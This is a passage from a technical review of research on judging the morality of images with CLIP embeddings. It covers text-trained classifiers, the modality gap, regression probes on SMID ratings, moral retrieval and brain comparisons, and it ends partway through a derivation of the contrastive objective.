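Park, Moon and Kim (2023), in *Ensuring Visual Commonsense Morality for Text-to-Image Generation*, label their scores for the same three models as accuracies. On SMID, the scores are 64.6%, 64.6% and 60.0%, all below the roughly 67% that would come from calling all 2,941 photographs moral. On the sexual intent set, they are 49.3% for ViT-B/32, 42.0% for ViT-B/16 and 52.0% for ViT-L/14. ViT-B/16 has the lowest accuracy on this set, despite having by far the highest F-measure.

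An accuracy and an F-measure together allow a rough reconstruction of what each model did. If a share $\pi$ of the pictures is immoral, and the classifier flags a share $r$ of these and a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-f)$$

and the F-measure gives a second equation in $r$ and $f$. For SMID, $\pi$ is about 0.33. For the sexual intent set I take it to be 0.4, and the two ViT-B/16 figures are compatible only if it lies between about 0.3 and 0.5. The reconstruction also assumes that the F-measure scores the detection of immoral pictures and that both papers describe the same predictions.

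| Encoder | SMID: immoral flagged | SMID: others flagged | Sexual intent: provocative flagged | Sexual intent: others flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 63% | 35% | 45% | 48% |
| ViT-B/16 | 58% | 32% | 91% | 90% |
| ViT-L/14 | 54% | 37% | 44% | 42% |

On SMID, all three models flag immoral pictures more often than other pictures, so some moral information transfers from sentences to photographs. On the sexual intent set, none of them separates the two classes. ViT-B/16 gets its high F-measure there by flagging nearly everything, which may also be how it reached 0.837 on the NSFW set.

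The classifier did better on violence. Jeong and colleagues also classified whole clips from the violence set by averaging each clip's frame probabilities, and reached 72.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. By the same arithmetic, the classifier flagged about 77% of the violent clips and 32% of the peaceful ones. Violence probably transfers better than sexual content because ETHICS scenarios describe acts such as hitting people, and a provocative celebrity portrait often shows no act.

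### A benchmark with no moral images

Jeong and colleagues built their own benchmark of 2,172 pictures by running Google image searches for 25 phrases and removing irrelevant results by hand. The phrases cover felonies ("armed robbery", "kidnapping"), antisocial behaviour ("exam cheating", "jaywalking") and environmental pollution ("fly-tipping"). The researchers chose the felonies from the United States' federal criminal code.

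Every picture in the benchmark is meant to be immoral, so a program that flagged every picture would get a perfect score. To interpret ViT-B/32's score of 0.962, we need to know how often the same classifier flags ordinary pictures, and COCO provides an estimate.

With only immoral pictures in the set, every flag is correct and precision is 1. The formula then gives

$$0.962=\frac{1}{0.2+0.8/R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad R\approx 0.95$$

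so the classifier flagged about 95% of the benchmark. COCO has the opposite problem, since it has no immoral class to detect. Suppose that the score there measures how well the classifier recognises moral pictures. Precision is again 1, and 0.668 gives a recall of 0.62, which means that it flagged the other 38% of ordinary photographs.

Both percentages depend on the assumed formula and on this guess about how Jeong and colleagues scored COCO. Park and colleagues report the same benchmark figures (0.962, 0.776 and 0.720) but call them accuracies. If that label is correct, the figures are the shares of pictures flagged. Both of Park and colleagues' papers give the COCO score of ViT-B/32 as 0.688 rather than 0.668, so one figure is presumably a misprint. The ranges below cover all these possibilities.

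| Encoder | Benchmark pictures flagged | COCO pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 95–96% | 31–38% |
| ViT-B/16 | 73–78% | 32–37% |
| ViT-L/14 | 67–72% | 37–42% |

On any reading, the classifier flags about a third of ordinary photographs. Suppose a website receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 show something immoral. If the classifier flags 95% of immoral pictures and 38% of harmless ones, as on the first reading, it would flag 95 immoral pictures and about 3,760 harmless ones, so only about one in forty flagged pictures would be immoral. The ViT-B/32 classifier distinguishes the benchmark from COCO, but its score of 0.962 is a poor guide to how it would perform on a mixture of pictures.

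Jeong and colleagues also compare average immorality scores within the benchmark. Felonies average 0.858, antisocial behaviour 0.809 and pollution 0.762, an order they consider similar to human intuition. The scores for individual phrases match intuition less well. Drowsy driving ties with burglary at 0.865, slightly above kidnapping at 0.862, and manspreading (sitting with one's legs wide apart on public transport) scores 0.837, higher than car vandalism at 0.811.

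### What people thought of the flagged images

Jeong and colleagues recruited 172 people to rate the immorality of 100 pictures on a five-point scale. The pictures came from four sources:

| Source | Median rating |
|---|---|
| Jeong and colleagues' benchmark | 4.10 |
| ImageNet pictures flagged by their classifier | 3.14 |
| ImageNet pictures flagged by Schramowski and Kersting's method | 2.82 |
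| COCO | 1.91 |

The score of 4.10 shows that people found the benchmark's pictures immoral, but it isn't evidence about the classifier. The score of 3.14 is more informative because ImageNet is mostly pictures of ordinary objects and animals, yet people found the ones this classifier picked out clearly worse than COCO's everyday scenes.

Jeong and colleagues conclude from the difference between 3.14 and 2.82 that learning from text generalises better than learning from a small set of images. I don't think the study supports this. Its 100 pictures came from four sources, so each median depends on a modest number of them. Asking raters about immorality also favoured Jeong and colleagues' classifier, because Schramowski and Kersting were looking for offensive content.

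For this study, Jeong and colleagues flagged a picture only if its probability was above 0.9. For the video clips, they used a cut-off of 0.7. The cut-off behind the 95% on the benchmark must have been lower than 0.9, because otherwise the average probabilities there would have been higher. The need for different cut-offs reflects a more general problem with classifiers that are trained on text and applied to images.

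### The modality gap

CLIP places images and captions in separate regions of its embedding space. In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) scaled each embedding from 5,000 COCO image-caption pairs to length 1 and found a distance of 0.82 between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding. They called this offset the modality gap.

The gap between CLIP's image and text embeddings is larger than most differences in content. The cosine similarity between two random photographs averages 0.47, and between two random captions it averages 0.51. Between a photograph and its own caption, it is typically only about 0.3. By this measure, a picture of a dog is more similar to a picture of a bus than to the words "a picture of a dog". This doesn't hurt CLIP's usual task, which compares a picture only with texts.

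Liang and colleagues attribute the gap to both the initial weights and the training. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone of directions, and different random weights give different cones. CLIP has two encoders, so it starts with two separate cones. Contrastive training need not bring them together, because it rewards a picture for being closer to its own caption than to other captions, however far away all of them are. When they moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, the training loss went up.

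They also trained two models from scratch on COCO. In the one that started from ordinary random weights, the gap between image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30. For the other, they first rotated the text embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the gap to 0.04, but training widened it to 0.75.

Researchers still disagree about the cause of the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including mismatched training pairs, too little training and captions that leave out much of what a picture contains. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appeared in a simulation without several of the suspected causes, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) also attributes the gap mainly to the contrastive loss, and proposes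 a different loss that closes it.

### Why a classifier can cross the gap

For a text-trained classifier, the shape of the gap matters more than its cause. Suppose that every image embedding $v$ equals the embedding $t$ of its caption plus the same offset $g$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then gives the image a score of

$$w\cdot v+b=(w\cdot t+b)+w\cdot g$$

A photograph's score differs from its caption's by $w\cdot g$, which is the same for every photograph. If $w\cdot g$ is −1.0, a photograph of a theft whose caption would score 0.7 gets −0.3, which is below the cut-off of 0, so the classifier labels it innocent. A photograph of a picnic whose caption would score −0.4 gets −1.4. The theft still ranks above the picnic, but the classifier flags neither. If $w\cdot g$ were +1.0, the photographs would score 1.7 and 0.6, and the classifier would flag both.

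A constant offset therefore preserves the ranking but moves the correct cut-off. The method with written labels has a similar weakness, because an offset in the image embeddings changes the difference between a picture's two cosines by about $g\cdot(t_{\text{neg}}-t_{\text{pos}})$. This may partly explain why the method's natural cut-off at zero was wrong for the other picnic photograph.

In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) checked how constant the offset is. For each of the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, they subtracted the average caption embedding from the average image embedding. The 80 offsets had nearly the same length (0.88 ± 0.04) and direction (an average cosine of 0.94 with the overall offset), so a constant offset is a good approximation for classes of pictures.

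The overall offset is much less accurate for individual pictures. The offset between one photograph and its own caption had an average length of 1.18 and a cosine of 0.70 with the overall offset. The part shared by all pairs is therefore about 1.18 × 0.70, or 0.83, long, which agrees with Liang and colleagues' 0.82. By Pythagoras, the part specific to each pair is about 0.84 long, as large as the shared part. Because this part differs between pictures, it can change their ranking.

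Under favourable conditions even the cut-off survives. Zhang and colleagues prove that a linear classifier gives a photograph and its caption identical scores if four conditions hold:

- The offset is the same for every pair.
- All embeddings of one kind have the same component along the offset.
- The rest of each embedding averages to zero.
- Training minimises a squared error, with balanced targets and a penalty on large weights.

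Under these conditions, any weight along $g$ adds the same constant to every training score. The targets average to zero, so that constant only increases the error. The best classifier therefore has $w\cdot g=0$, and applying it to images instead of sentences does not shift the scores.

Jeong and colleagues' classifier only partly meets these conditions, because it uses a different loss and isn't linear. Its tanh layer compresses differences between large inputs. For example, tanh(0.5) and tanh(1.0) differ by 0.30, but adding an offset of 2 to both inputs shrinks the difference to 0.01. The amount of shrinkage varies between hidden units, so even a constant offset can change which of two photographs gets the higher score.

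### How much survives in practice

Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on COCO captions to detect the 80 kinds of object and then applied them to the photographs. They also tried centring, which means subtracting the average caption embedding from every caption and the average image embedding from every photograph. If $v=t+g$ for every pair, the averages differ by $g$ too, so centring removes the offset exactly. The scores are F1 scores pooled over all 80 objects:

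| Classifier | On captions | On photographs | On photographs, with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained on captions | 0.698 | 0.532 | 0.578 |
| Small network, trained on captions | 0.712 | 0.636 | 0.660 |
| Linear, trained on photographs | 0.564 | 0.728 | 0.728 |

An untrained classifier scored about 0.07, so most of what the classifiers learned from captions transfers. Centring improves the linear classifier's score on photographs, but closes only about a quarter of the gap to the classifier trained on photographs. It closes much more of the gap in loss, which falls from 0.157 to 0.066, compared with 0.050 for the classifier trained on photographs. This is consistent with centring mostly correcting the size of the classifier's outputs and doing less to improve their ranking.

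Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment is closer to Jeong and colleagues' situation because the training texts didn't describe the pictures. They made the texts by inserting 1,000 class names into 80 templates. A linear classifier trained on these texts classified 99.7% of new texts correctly but only 49.5% of photographs, and centring raised the latter to 50.5%. A classifier trained on photographs reached 70.9%. Zhang and colleagues blame the lack of variety in the texts.

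ETHICS scenarios differ even more from captions. They are written in the first person and often mention motives and past events, and half of the training set consists of long domestic disputes. A caption for a picture of a dog eating, for example, would rarely include that the meat had expired and belonged to a neighbour. Closing the modality gap does not remove this difference in content.

### Does the gap explain the unstable scores?

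The modality gap could plausibly cause some of the instability in Jeong and colleagues' results, but they did not test this. Each of the three CLIP models has its own gap $g$, and each classifier has its own weights, so the shift in scores could be negative for one model and positive for another. A cut-off at 0.5 would then flag few pictures with the first model and nearly all with the second. The three models' results on the sexual intent set look much like this.

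Later work by Park and colleagues gives some indirect support for this. They trained the same kind of network with new settings and, in the 2024 paper, scaled every embedding to length 1. Scaling matters because a network's output, unlike cosine similarity, depends on the lengths of the embeddings. With ViT-B/32, the COCO score rose from 0.688 to 0.816, and the sexual intent score rose from 0.434 to 0.732.

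The 2024 paper reports gains on all its datasets but doesn't include Jeong and colleagues' benchmark. In the 2023 paper, which does include it, the score on that benchmark fell from 0.962 to 0.816. If these figures are accuracies, the original classifier flagged 96% of the immoral pictures and 31% of COCO, while the new one flagged 82% and 18%. The difference between the two rates barely changed (65 points before, 63 after). On these two datasets, retuning seems to have moved the cut-off without making the classifier better at telling the pictures apart.

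A constant shift would move all the scores from one model in the same direction, so it can't be the whole explanation. According to the reconstruction above, ViT-B/16 flags slightly fewer SMID pictures than ViT-B/32 but twice as many celebrity pictures, so the two classifiers must also rank pictures differently. Chance in training may also contribute. With the new settings, which include scaling, Park and colleagues still got varied results on the sexual intent set, with 0.732, 0.634 and 0.377 for the three CLIP models. Liang and colleagues measured the gap between image and text embeddings on embeddings of length 1, so scaling to that length doesn't remove it.

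Two easy checks would help. The first is to measure how well the scores rank the pictures, as with written labels, because a constant shift doesn't change the ranking. The second is to repeat the tests with centred embeddings.

### Remedies for the gap

Centring needs care in moral classification because it assumes that the two collections have the same average content. Roughly half of the ETHICS scenarios describe wrongs, while nearly all web photographs are harmless. After centring, an ordinary photograph would sit near the average ETHICS scenario, close to the classifier's boundary, and the classifier might flag many harmless pictures. Centring Jeong and colleagues' benchmark on its own average would be worse, since it would subtract whatever its immoral pictures have in common.

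Centring works well in search, where this problem is less serious. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) applies it to collections that contain both pictures and texts. The gap lowers the quality of the search results. Subtracting the two averages made them better than those of a generative embedding model that needs 75 times as much computation.

Other methods address the differences that remain after centring. *Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (2024) first removes the gap, then adds random noise to the embeddings during training. The noise imitates the differences between pictures and their captions, which makes the trained model less sensitive to them. *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* (2025) also adjusts the spread of each number in the text embeddings to match the image embeddings, then adds noise. Like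 Jeong and colleagues, both papers train models on one kind of input for use on another, but neither tests moral judgement.

After centring, the distance between the two averages is always zero, so it can't show whether the gap has closed. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) therefore uses further measures, such as whether a linear classifier can still distinguish image embeddings from text embeddings.

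Closing the gap doesn't reliably improve results. Liang and colleagues found that the best size depended on the task. A smaller gap raised accuracy on satellite photographs from 54.1% to 56.5%, while a larger one slightly raised accuracy on a set of small everyday pictures. They also had CLIP label photographs of faces from a list that included "thief", "criminal" and several animals. Widening the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced offensive labels for every racial group and hardly changed overall accuracy. For white faces, which received the most offensive labels, the rate fell from 15.7% to 13.7%.

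More recent work confirms that the effect is unpredictable. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) studies cases where a correction narrows the gap without improving classification, and how the correction changes which classes CLIP predicts. *Closing the Modality Gap via Simplex-Constrained Representations* (2026) describes the gap's practical effect as actively debated.

### Editing AI-generated images

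Park and colleagues use the text-trained classifier to make Stable Diffusion's output less immoral, because the model's built-in safety checker let through pictures for prompts such as "A child is smoking". Their system scores how immoral a picture is, finds what raises the score, and changes that part.

The system finds which words in a prompt are responsible for a picture's score by hiding different combinations of words, generating a new picture from the rest each time, and scoring each picture. A word's importance is the average score of the pictures generated with that word kept in the prompt. For the prompt "People shooting a gun at each other", "gun" gets 0.7 and "people" gets 0.05. The system also makes a heat map of the responsible parts of a picture by covering random patches and averaging the scores in the same way.

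The system can then blur the highlighted area or replace it with something else. In one example, it replaced a gun with a telescope. It can also add a word to the prompt, changing "gun" to "water gun". Finally, it can edit the image to match a caption from a model trained on COCO, whose captions are mostly innocuous. That model described people shooting at each other as "a man wearing a helmet and holding a camera". Its captions can still be violent, though, and it described a torture scene as a man cutting another man's neck with scissors.

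Park and colleagues asked 178 people to rate the original and edited pictures for ten prompts. Every editing method except blurring significantly reduced the perceived immorality, and filling in the highlighted area reduced it most. The classifier's scores fell in a similar pattern, which the researchers take as confirmation that it matches human perception. This is weak confirmation, because the system used the same classifier to decide which areas to replace, so its scores were likely to fall regardless of what people thought of the result.

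The 2024 paper also compares CLIP with ALIGN, another image-text model. CLIP with ViT-B/32 scored higher on three datasets, by at most 0.022, and lower on the sexual intent set, by 0.042. Park and colleagues suggest that ALIGN did worse because its training data had been filtered for safety and so contained fewer immoral examples. The differences are too small to support this, because switching between CLIP models alone changed scores by up to 0.355.

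All ten prompts in the rating study described something disturbing, so the study can't show what the system would do to harmless pictures. The retuned classifier still flagged roughly one in five COCO photographs. If AI-generated pictures of everyday scenes are similar, the system would also try to correct about a fifth of those.

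## Predicting human moral ratings from frozen embeddings

A two-class classifier loses much of the information in SMID's ratings. Predicting each photograph's average rating, on a scale from 1 to 5, needs no cut-off and uses all 2,941 photographs, including the 1,267 neutral ones that the Q16 tests left out.

### Ridge regression

Zhu, Ramezani and Xu (2025), in *Visual moral inference and communication*, did this with ridge regression, a kind of linear probe. It predicts a photograph's rating $y$ from its embedding $v$ as $w\cdot v+b$, and chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

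$$\sum_i (y_i-w\cdot v_i-b)^2+\alpha\|w\|^2$$

The first term is the squared error on the training photographs. The second penalizes large weights, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the 512 weights could fit much of the accidental detail in the about 2,350 training photographs.

The penalty affects some properties more than others. Suppose that 100 photographs have ratings either one point above the middle of the scale or one point below it, and that one number in the embedding is 0.1 for the higher-rated photographs and −0.1 for the lower-rated ones. Without a penalty, the regression gives this number a weight of 10 and predicts every rating exactly. With α = 1, the best weight is 5, so the predictions lie half a point from the middle. If the number were 1 and −1 instead, the predictions with the same penalty would lie 0.99 points from the middle. Ridge regression therefore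 works best for properties that vary a lot across the embeddings.

The measure of fit is R², which compares the squared errors with those from predicting the average rating $\bar y$ every time:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

If three photographs have ratings of 1, 3 and 5 and the predictions $\hat y$ are 2, 3 and 4, the squared errors add up to 2. Predicting the mean rating, 3, every time gives 8, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75.

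### Results on SMID

Zhu and colleagues trained on 80% of the photographs and tested on the rest. They chose α using three rounds of ten-fold cross-validation within the training set. The image embeddings came from CLIP ViT-B/32.

For comparison, they also predicted the ratings from text. SMID has no captions, so they had Microsoft's Azure AI write one for each photograph. They then turned the captions into word counts, CLIP text embeddings, and embeddings from six sentence encoders, which are models trained on text alone. The table gives R² on the test photographs, with the sentence encoder that did best on morality:

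| Input | Morality | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption, word counts | 0.375 | 0.387 | 0.305 | 0.415 | 0.444 | 0.337 |
| Caption, sentence encoder | 0.452 | 0.455 | 0.348 | 0.458 | 0.501 | 0.363 |
| Caption, CLIP | 0.431 | 0.468 | 0.352 | 0.470 | 0.517 | 0.363 |
| Greyscale image, CLIP | 0.625 | 0.588 | 0.542 | 0.610 | 0.621 | 0.534 |
| Colour image, CLIP | 0.674 | 0.636 | 0.580 | 0.641 | 0.656 | 0.576 |
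| Image and caption, CLIP | 0.676 | 0.651 | 0.570 | 0.643 | 0.670 | 0.582 |

For the five foundations, the regression predicts SMID's relevance ratings, which don't distinguish good from bad.

An R² of 0.674 is a good result for a linear probe on frozen embeddings. The typical error is still about 57% of the ratings' standard deviation (the square root of 1 − 0.674), so the probe is better at ranking a collection of photographs than at judging a single one.

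Disagreement between raters can explain only a little of the error for morality. A model can't predict the chance component of an average rating, so the reliability of the averages puts a ceiling on R². By the guidelines that Crone and colleagues use, the reliability $r$ of a single moral rating is between 0.40 and 0.60. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

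With 30 raters and $r$ = 0.40, this is 0.95, so a perfect model could reach an R² of at least about 0.95.

The ceiling may be much lower for fairness, the foundation on which single raters agreed least. Crone and colleagues report only that the averages for every scale have a reliability of at least 0.75. If fairness is near that minimum, its 0.580 is 77% of what is attainable, compared with 71% for morality. The low score for fairness therefore doesn't show that CLIP's embeddings hold less information about it. Condez and colleagues also got their weakest classification results on fairness. They attribute this to the difficulty of showing an abstract concept in a picture, which could be true even if the ceiling is also lower.

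Removing colour lowered R² for morality by 0.05, so most of the signal doesn't depend on colour. Zhu and colleagues connect the drop with psychological research in which people associate black with pollution and white with purity. A simpler explanation is that blood and fire are harder to recognise in greyscale.

Zhu and colleagues also conclude that text can strengthen predictions from images, but the table gives little support for this. Adding the caption raised R² by 0.001 for morality and lowered it for fairness. With about 590 test photographs, each score has a sampling error of around 0.02. They added the caption and image embeddings element by element, which may have hidden a larger benefit because the regression then has to apply the same weights to both. Concatenating the embeddings would allow separate weights.

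*Visual Moral Inference and Communication* (2026), the journal version in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, has an almost identical abstract, with the same findings on SMID and news photographs and no new ones.

### How much depends on the captions

The largest difference in the table is between images and captions. Zhu and colleagues conclude from it that models based on text alone can't capture people's fine-grained moral judgements of images, but they tested only one machine-written caption per photograph.

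Machine-written captions are a poor source of moral information. Zhu and colleagues also tried Google's Vertex AI, but its safety rules blocked captions for some sensitive images. Condez and colleagues, who needed captions to train MoralCLIP, found that most captioning models either refuse to describe morally negative images or soften the description, so they chose a less restricted model.

Machine-written image captions tend to be emotionally flat. *Evaluating authenticity and quality of image captions via sentiment and semantic analyses* (2024) found strong sentiment in about 6% of human-written captions for COCO photographs, compared with about 1.5% of machine-written ones.

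Azure's captions contained some moral content. The regression on word counts linked "soldier", "police" and "saluting" to authority, and "crashed", "destroyed" and "explosion" to care. But the captions contained only 1,579 different words, not counting very common ones such as "the". Sentence encoders, which also represent how words fit together, improved on the word counts by less than 0.08 for morality, so most of the captions' predictive value apparently came from which words they contained.

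Would better captions close the gap? The nearest test used ratings of beauty. Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, varied both the captioning model and the text encoder, and measured how much of the explainable variation in the ratings a linear regression could predict:

| Input | Explainable variation predicted |
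|---|---|
| Basic captions, GPT-2 | 39% |
| Basic captions, sentence encoder | 52% |
| Better captions, sentence encoder | 60% |
| Images, CLIP ViT-B/32 | 83% |

Zhu and colleagues already used sentence encoders, so the relevant improvement is from 52% to 60%, which closes about a quarter of the remaining gap to the image embeddings. Closing a similar share of the gap on SMID would raise R² for morality from 0.45 to about 0.51. This estimate is rough because beauty may be harder to put into words than cruelty, and Azure's captions may already be better than the basic ones in this experiment.

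Longer captions might improve predictions. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, used caption embeddings to predict brain activity in eight people who had seen the photographs but not the captions. Machine-written captions of roughly 30 words predicted the activity better than human-written ones of 11 words, but the gains were small. In brain areas that respond to places, the correlation between predicted and measured activity rose from 0.32 to 0.36. Caption embeddings also matched people's judgements of how similar photographs were more closely than embeddings from vision-only models did.

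Text in general is therefore less limited than Zhu and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Short captions probably account for some of the difference between 0.452 and 0.674, but the beauty results suggest that they don't account for all of it. Repeating the regression with captions several sentences long, written by people or by a model that describes violence plainly, would show how much of the difference is due to the short captions.

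### Readable information and used information

The weights in a probe are fitted to human ratings, and CLIP never uses them. A good fit shows that CLIP's embeddings contain information that predicts the ratings, but not that CLIP relies on this information when matching images with captions. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this as a main limitation of probes, because they reveal a correlation between a model's internal representation and a property that may have no role in the model's own predictions.

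*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows the problem in vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count accurately from the parts of the representation belonging to the objects, but replacing those parts with the corresponding ones from another picture did not change the model's answer, so the model was no longer using them. In the middle layers, the same replacement did change the answer, although probes found little information about the count there.

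*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar split in a model that checks factual statements. Removing features that only the probe used changed the probe's output but not the model's answers. Removing features that both the probe and the model used flipped the model's answers much more often.

*CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that linear probes can read which attribute belongs to which object, such as which of two blocks is red, from CLIP's embedding of either an image or a caption. The cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings hardly reflects this information, because the two encoders store it along different directions. On three test sets, the cosine similarity between the image probes' weights and the text probes' weights was at most 0.20.

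A comparable test for moral content would remove the component along the probe's direction $w$ from every image embedding, then check how well CLIP still matches photographs with their captions. If matching got worse mainly for scenes of cruelty or kindness, that would be good evidence that CLIP uses this direction.

A probe may also detect a different property from the one it was meant to detect. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) tested probes on representations built to contain no trace of a concept. When the concept was unrelated to everything else in the data, the probes did no better than guessing. When it was correlated with a feature that the representation did contain, the probes appeared to detect it, and their accuracy rose with the correlation. In SMID, moral ratings correlate with weapons, wounds and how pleasant a picture is, so a probe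 could predict the ratings quite well from those features.

### Which photographs are neighbours

Condez and colleagues' retrieval test, on which CLIP did much worse than MoralCLIP, measures how highly a model ranks relevant photographs, unlike a regression. A photograph is relevant if it shares a moral label with the query photograph. For each relevant photograph, the test calculates the fraction of photographs up to and including that one that are relevant, then averages these fractions. If the relevant photographs rank first and fourth, the fractions are 1/1 and 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75.

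Chance level on this test is well above zero, because two random photographs often share a label. Condez and colleagues compare the models only with one another, but the label counts for a similar test set allow an estimate of chance level. In that set of about 240 SMID photographs, 87 have "neither" as their only moral label. The most common good label is on 86 photographs, and the most common bad label is on 53. A photograph's overall moral rating determines whether it can get good or bad labels, so none has both.

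Suppose first that photographs share a label only if they both have the commonest good label, both have the commonest bad label, or are both "neither". The probability that a random pair does so is

$$\left(\frac{86}{240}\right)^2+\left(\frac{53}{240}\right)^2+\left(\frac{87}{240}\right)^2\approx 0.31$$

If instead all the good photographs share one label and all the bad ones another, the probability is about 0.35. Random rankings score slightly higher than this in a small collection. With around 120 photographs (5% of the labelled SMID set), the chance level is roughly 33–37%.

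CLIP's mean score of 42.1% is then only 5 to 9 points above chance, so MoralCLIP's gain is more impressive than a rise from 42% to 72% suggests. CLIP's low score also fits the other measures. Photographs that share a label are on average only 5% more similar in its embedding space than photographs that don't.

The silhouette score is even lower. For each photograph, it compares the average distance $a$ to others in its own group with the average distance $b$ to the nearest other group, where the groups are good, bad and neutral:

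$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A score of 1 means the groups are tight and well separated, and 0 means they overlap completely. CLIP scores 0.013 and MoralCLIP 0.107, so the groups overlap heavily even after training on moral labels.

Condez and colleagues also retrained CLIP on the same images and captions without the moral loss term. The retrieval score barely changed, at 43.0%. Swapping images or captions between pairs with matching moral labels raised it to as much as 53.8%. Because the labels determined which pairs to swap, this is a weaker form of supervision, although they describe it as implicit learning.

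Their own labelling classifier, however, suggests that CLIP's image encoder retains the moral content of pictures. It keeps all of the encoder frozen except the last layer, and adds a small classifier for each foundation. Trained on SMID, it chose correctly between good, bad and neither for each foundation 83% of the time on average. The encoder was not fully frozen, and the test was easier because it left out borderline photographs, but so little retraining could hardly have worked this well if the encoder had discarded that content.

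### One direction among many

A probe can succeed on embeddings that fail the retrieval test. Suppose, for example, an embedding has three numbers. The first depends on whether the picture contains a dog, the second on whether the picture is in colour, and the third on whether it shows something good or bad.

| Photograph | Dog | Colour | Moral content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vet treating a dog, in colour | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
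| A man kicking a dog, in colour | 3 | 1 | −0.5 |
| A nurse comforting a patient, in black and white | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| A guard beating a prisoner, in black and white | −3 | −1 | −0.5 |

A probe with weights (0, 0, 2) gives the good photographs a score of 1 and the bad ones −1, so it classifies all four correctly. But the photograph of the vet has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the one of the man kicking a dog and −0.95 with the one of the nurse. Each photograph's nearest neighbour has the opposite moral label, because subject and colour dominate the similarity.

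Multiplying the third number by 10 changes the vet's similarity with the nurse to 0.43 and with the man kicking a dog to −0.43. Morally similar photographs are now nearest neighbours, although the embeddings contain the same information. Training on moral labels could raise the retrieval score in much the same way, by giving more weight to what CLIP already encodes. It could also add new information, and we can't tell from the retrieval score which of these happened.

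An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, so the moral direction can be informative and still have almost no effect on distances. Suppose two equally large groups differ along only one direction, which accounts for a share $x$ of the total variance. The average squared distance is proportional to $1-x$ within a group and to $1+x$ between groups. If $x$ is 2%, typical distances within and between groups are in the ratio 0.99 to 1.01, and the silhouette score is about 0.02. A probe along that direction could still classify every photograph correctly.

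CLIP's silhouette score of 0.013 is therefore consistent with a strong moral signal that makes up one or two per cent of the variance, or slightly more once the neutral group is included. The score is also consistent with Schramowski and colleagues' finding that the second-strongest direction in CLIP's embeddings of SMID roughly separates bad from good, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions that direction may account for only a few per cent of the variance.

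Zhu and colleagues' good fit and CLIP's low retrieval score don't conflict. To test whether CLIP's embeddings lack the moral information or other information outweighs it, a researcher could keep CLIP frozen, use the moral labels to learn only how to reweight the embeddings, and repeat the retrieval. A score near 72% would mean that the embeddings already contained the information.

### Ten moral categories and the visual cortex

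Lauer, Drożdż and colleagues (2025), in *MoralNet*, tried to predict which kind of moral content a photograph shows. They split each of the five foundations into a good and a bad category, such as care and harm, and assigned every SMID photograph to one of the ten. MoralNet offers a useful comparison with frozen image-text models, since it is a fine-tuned version of AlexNet, a 2012 image network trained on object recognition without captions.

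MoralNet chose the right category for 27.4% of 589 test photographs, compared with 10% for uniform random guessing among the ten categories. A classifier that received only the original AlexNet's probabilities for 1,000 object types reached 23.6%, or about 22 fewer correct photographs. Colour and other low-level features helped little, so most of MoralNet's success probably comes from recognising objects that tend to occur in each category.

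The low accuracy is partly due to the task, which accepts only one foundation as correct for each photograph. SMID's ratings for the five foundations are strongly correlated, so a sensible second choice can be marked wrong. For example, a photograph of a soldier carrying a wounded comrade could reasonably count as care, loyalty or authority.

Lauer and colleagues then compared MoralNet with the brain activity of thirty people, recorded in a scanner as they judged 120 of the photographs. Using activity in the occipital lobe, which contains most of the visual cortex, a linear classifier distinguished every pair of the ten categories better than chance. The researchers also used this activity to predict the outputs of MoralNet's final layer. The predicted and actual outputs had an average correlation of 0.193, about 80% of the maximum possible given the noise in the recordings. The correlation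 ranged from 0.08 for authority to 0.247 for cheating.

These results are weaker evidence about morality than they may appear. Each test held out one person, but that person had seen the same 120 photographs as everyone else. The classifier could succeed by learning how visual cortex responds to those photographs, without learning anything that applies to new examples of harm or loyalty. The photographs also came from the set used to develop MoralNet. Visual cortex and an object-recognition network would both respond to guns, faces and uniforms even if neither represented anything moral. Testing the classifier on new photographs and repeating the comparison with AlexNet before fine-tuning would show how much of the match depends on the moral categories.

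## What training on captions keeps and discards

CLIP is trained only to match pictures with captions, so how much moral content its embeddings retain depends largely on what people write in those captions.

### The ideal score

Take a picture $x$ and a batch of $N$ captions. One is the picture's own caption, which follows the distribution $p(t\mid x)$ of captions for such a picture. The others are random captions, which follow the overall distribution $p(t)$. If caption $i$ is the true one, the probability of getting this batch is

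$$p(t_i\mid x)\prod_{j\neq i}p(t_j)=\frac{p(t_i\mid x)}{p(t_i)}\prod_{j}p(t_j)$$

The product on the right is the same whichever caption is the true one, so it cancels when we compare the candidates. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $i$ belongs to the picture is

$$\frac{p(t_i\mid x)/p(t_i)}{\sum_j p(t_j\mid x)/p(t_j)}$$

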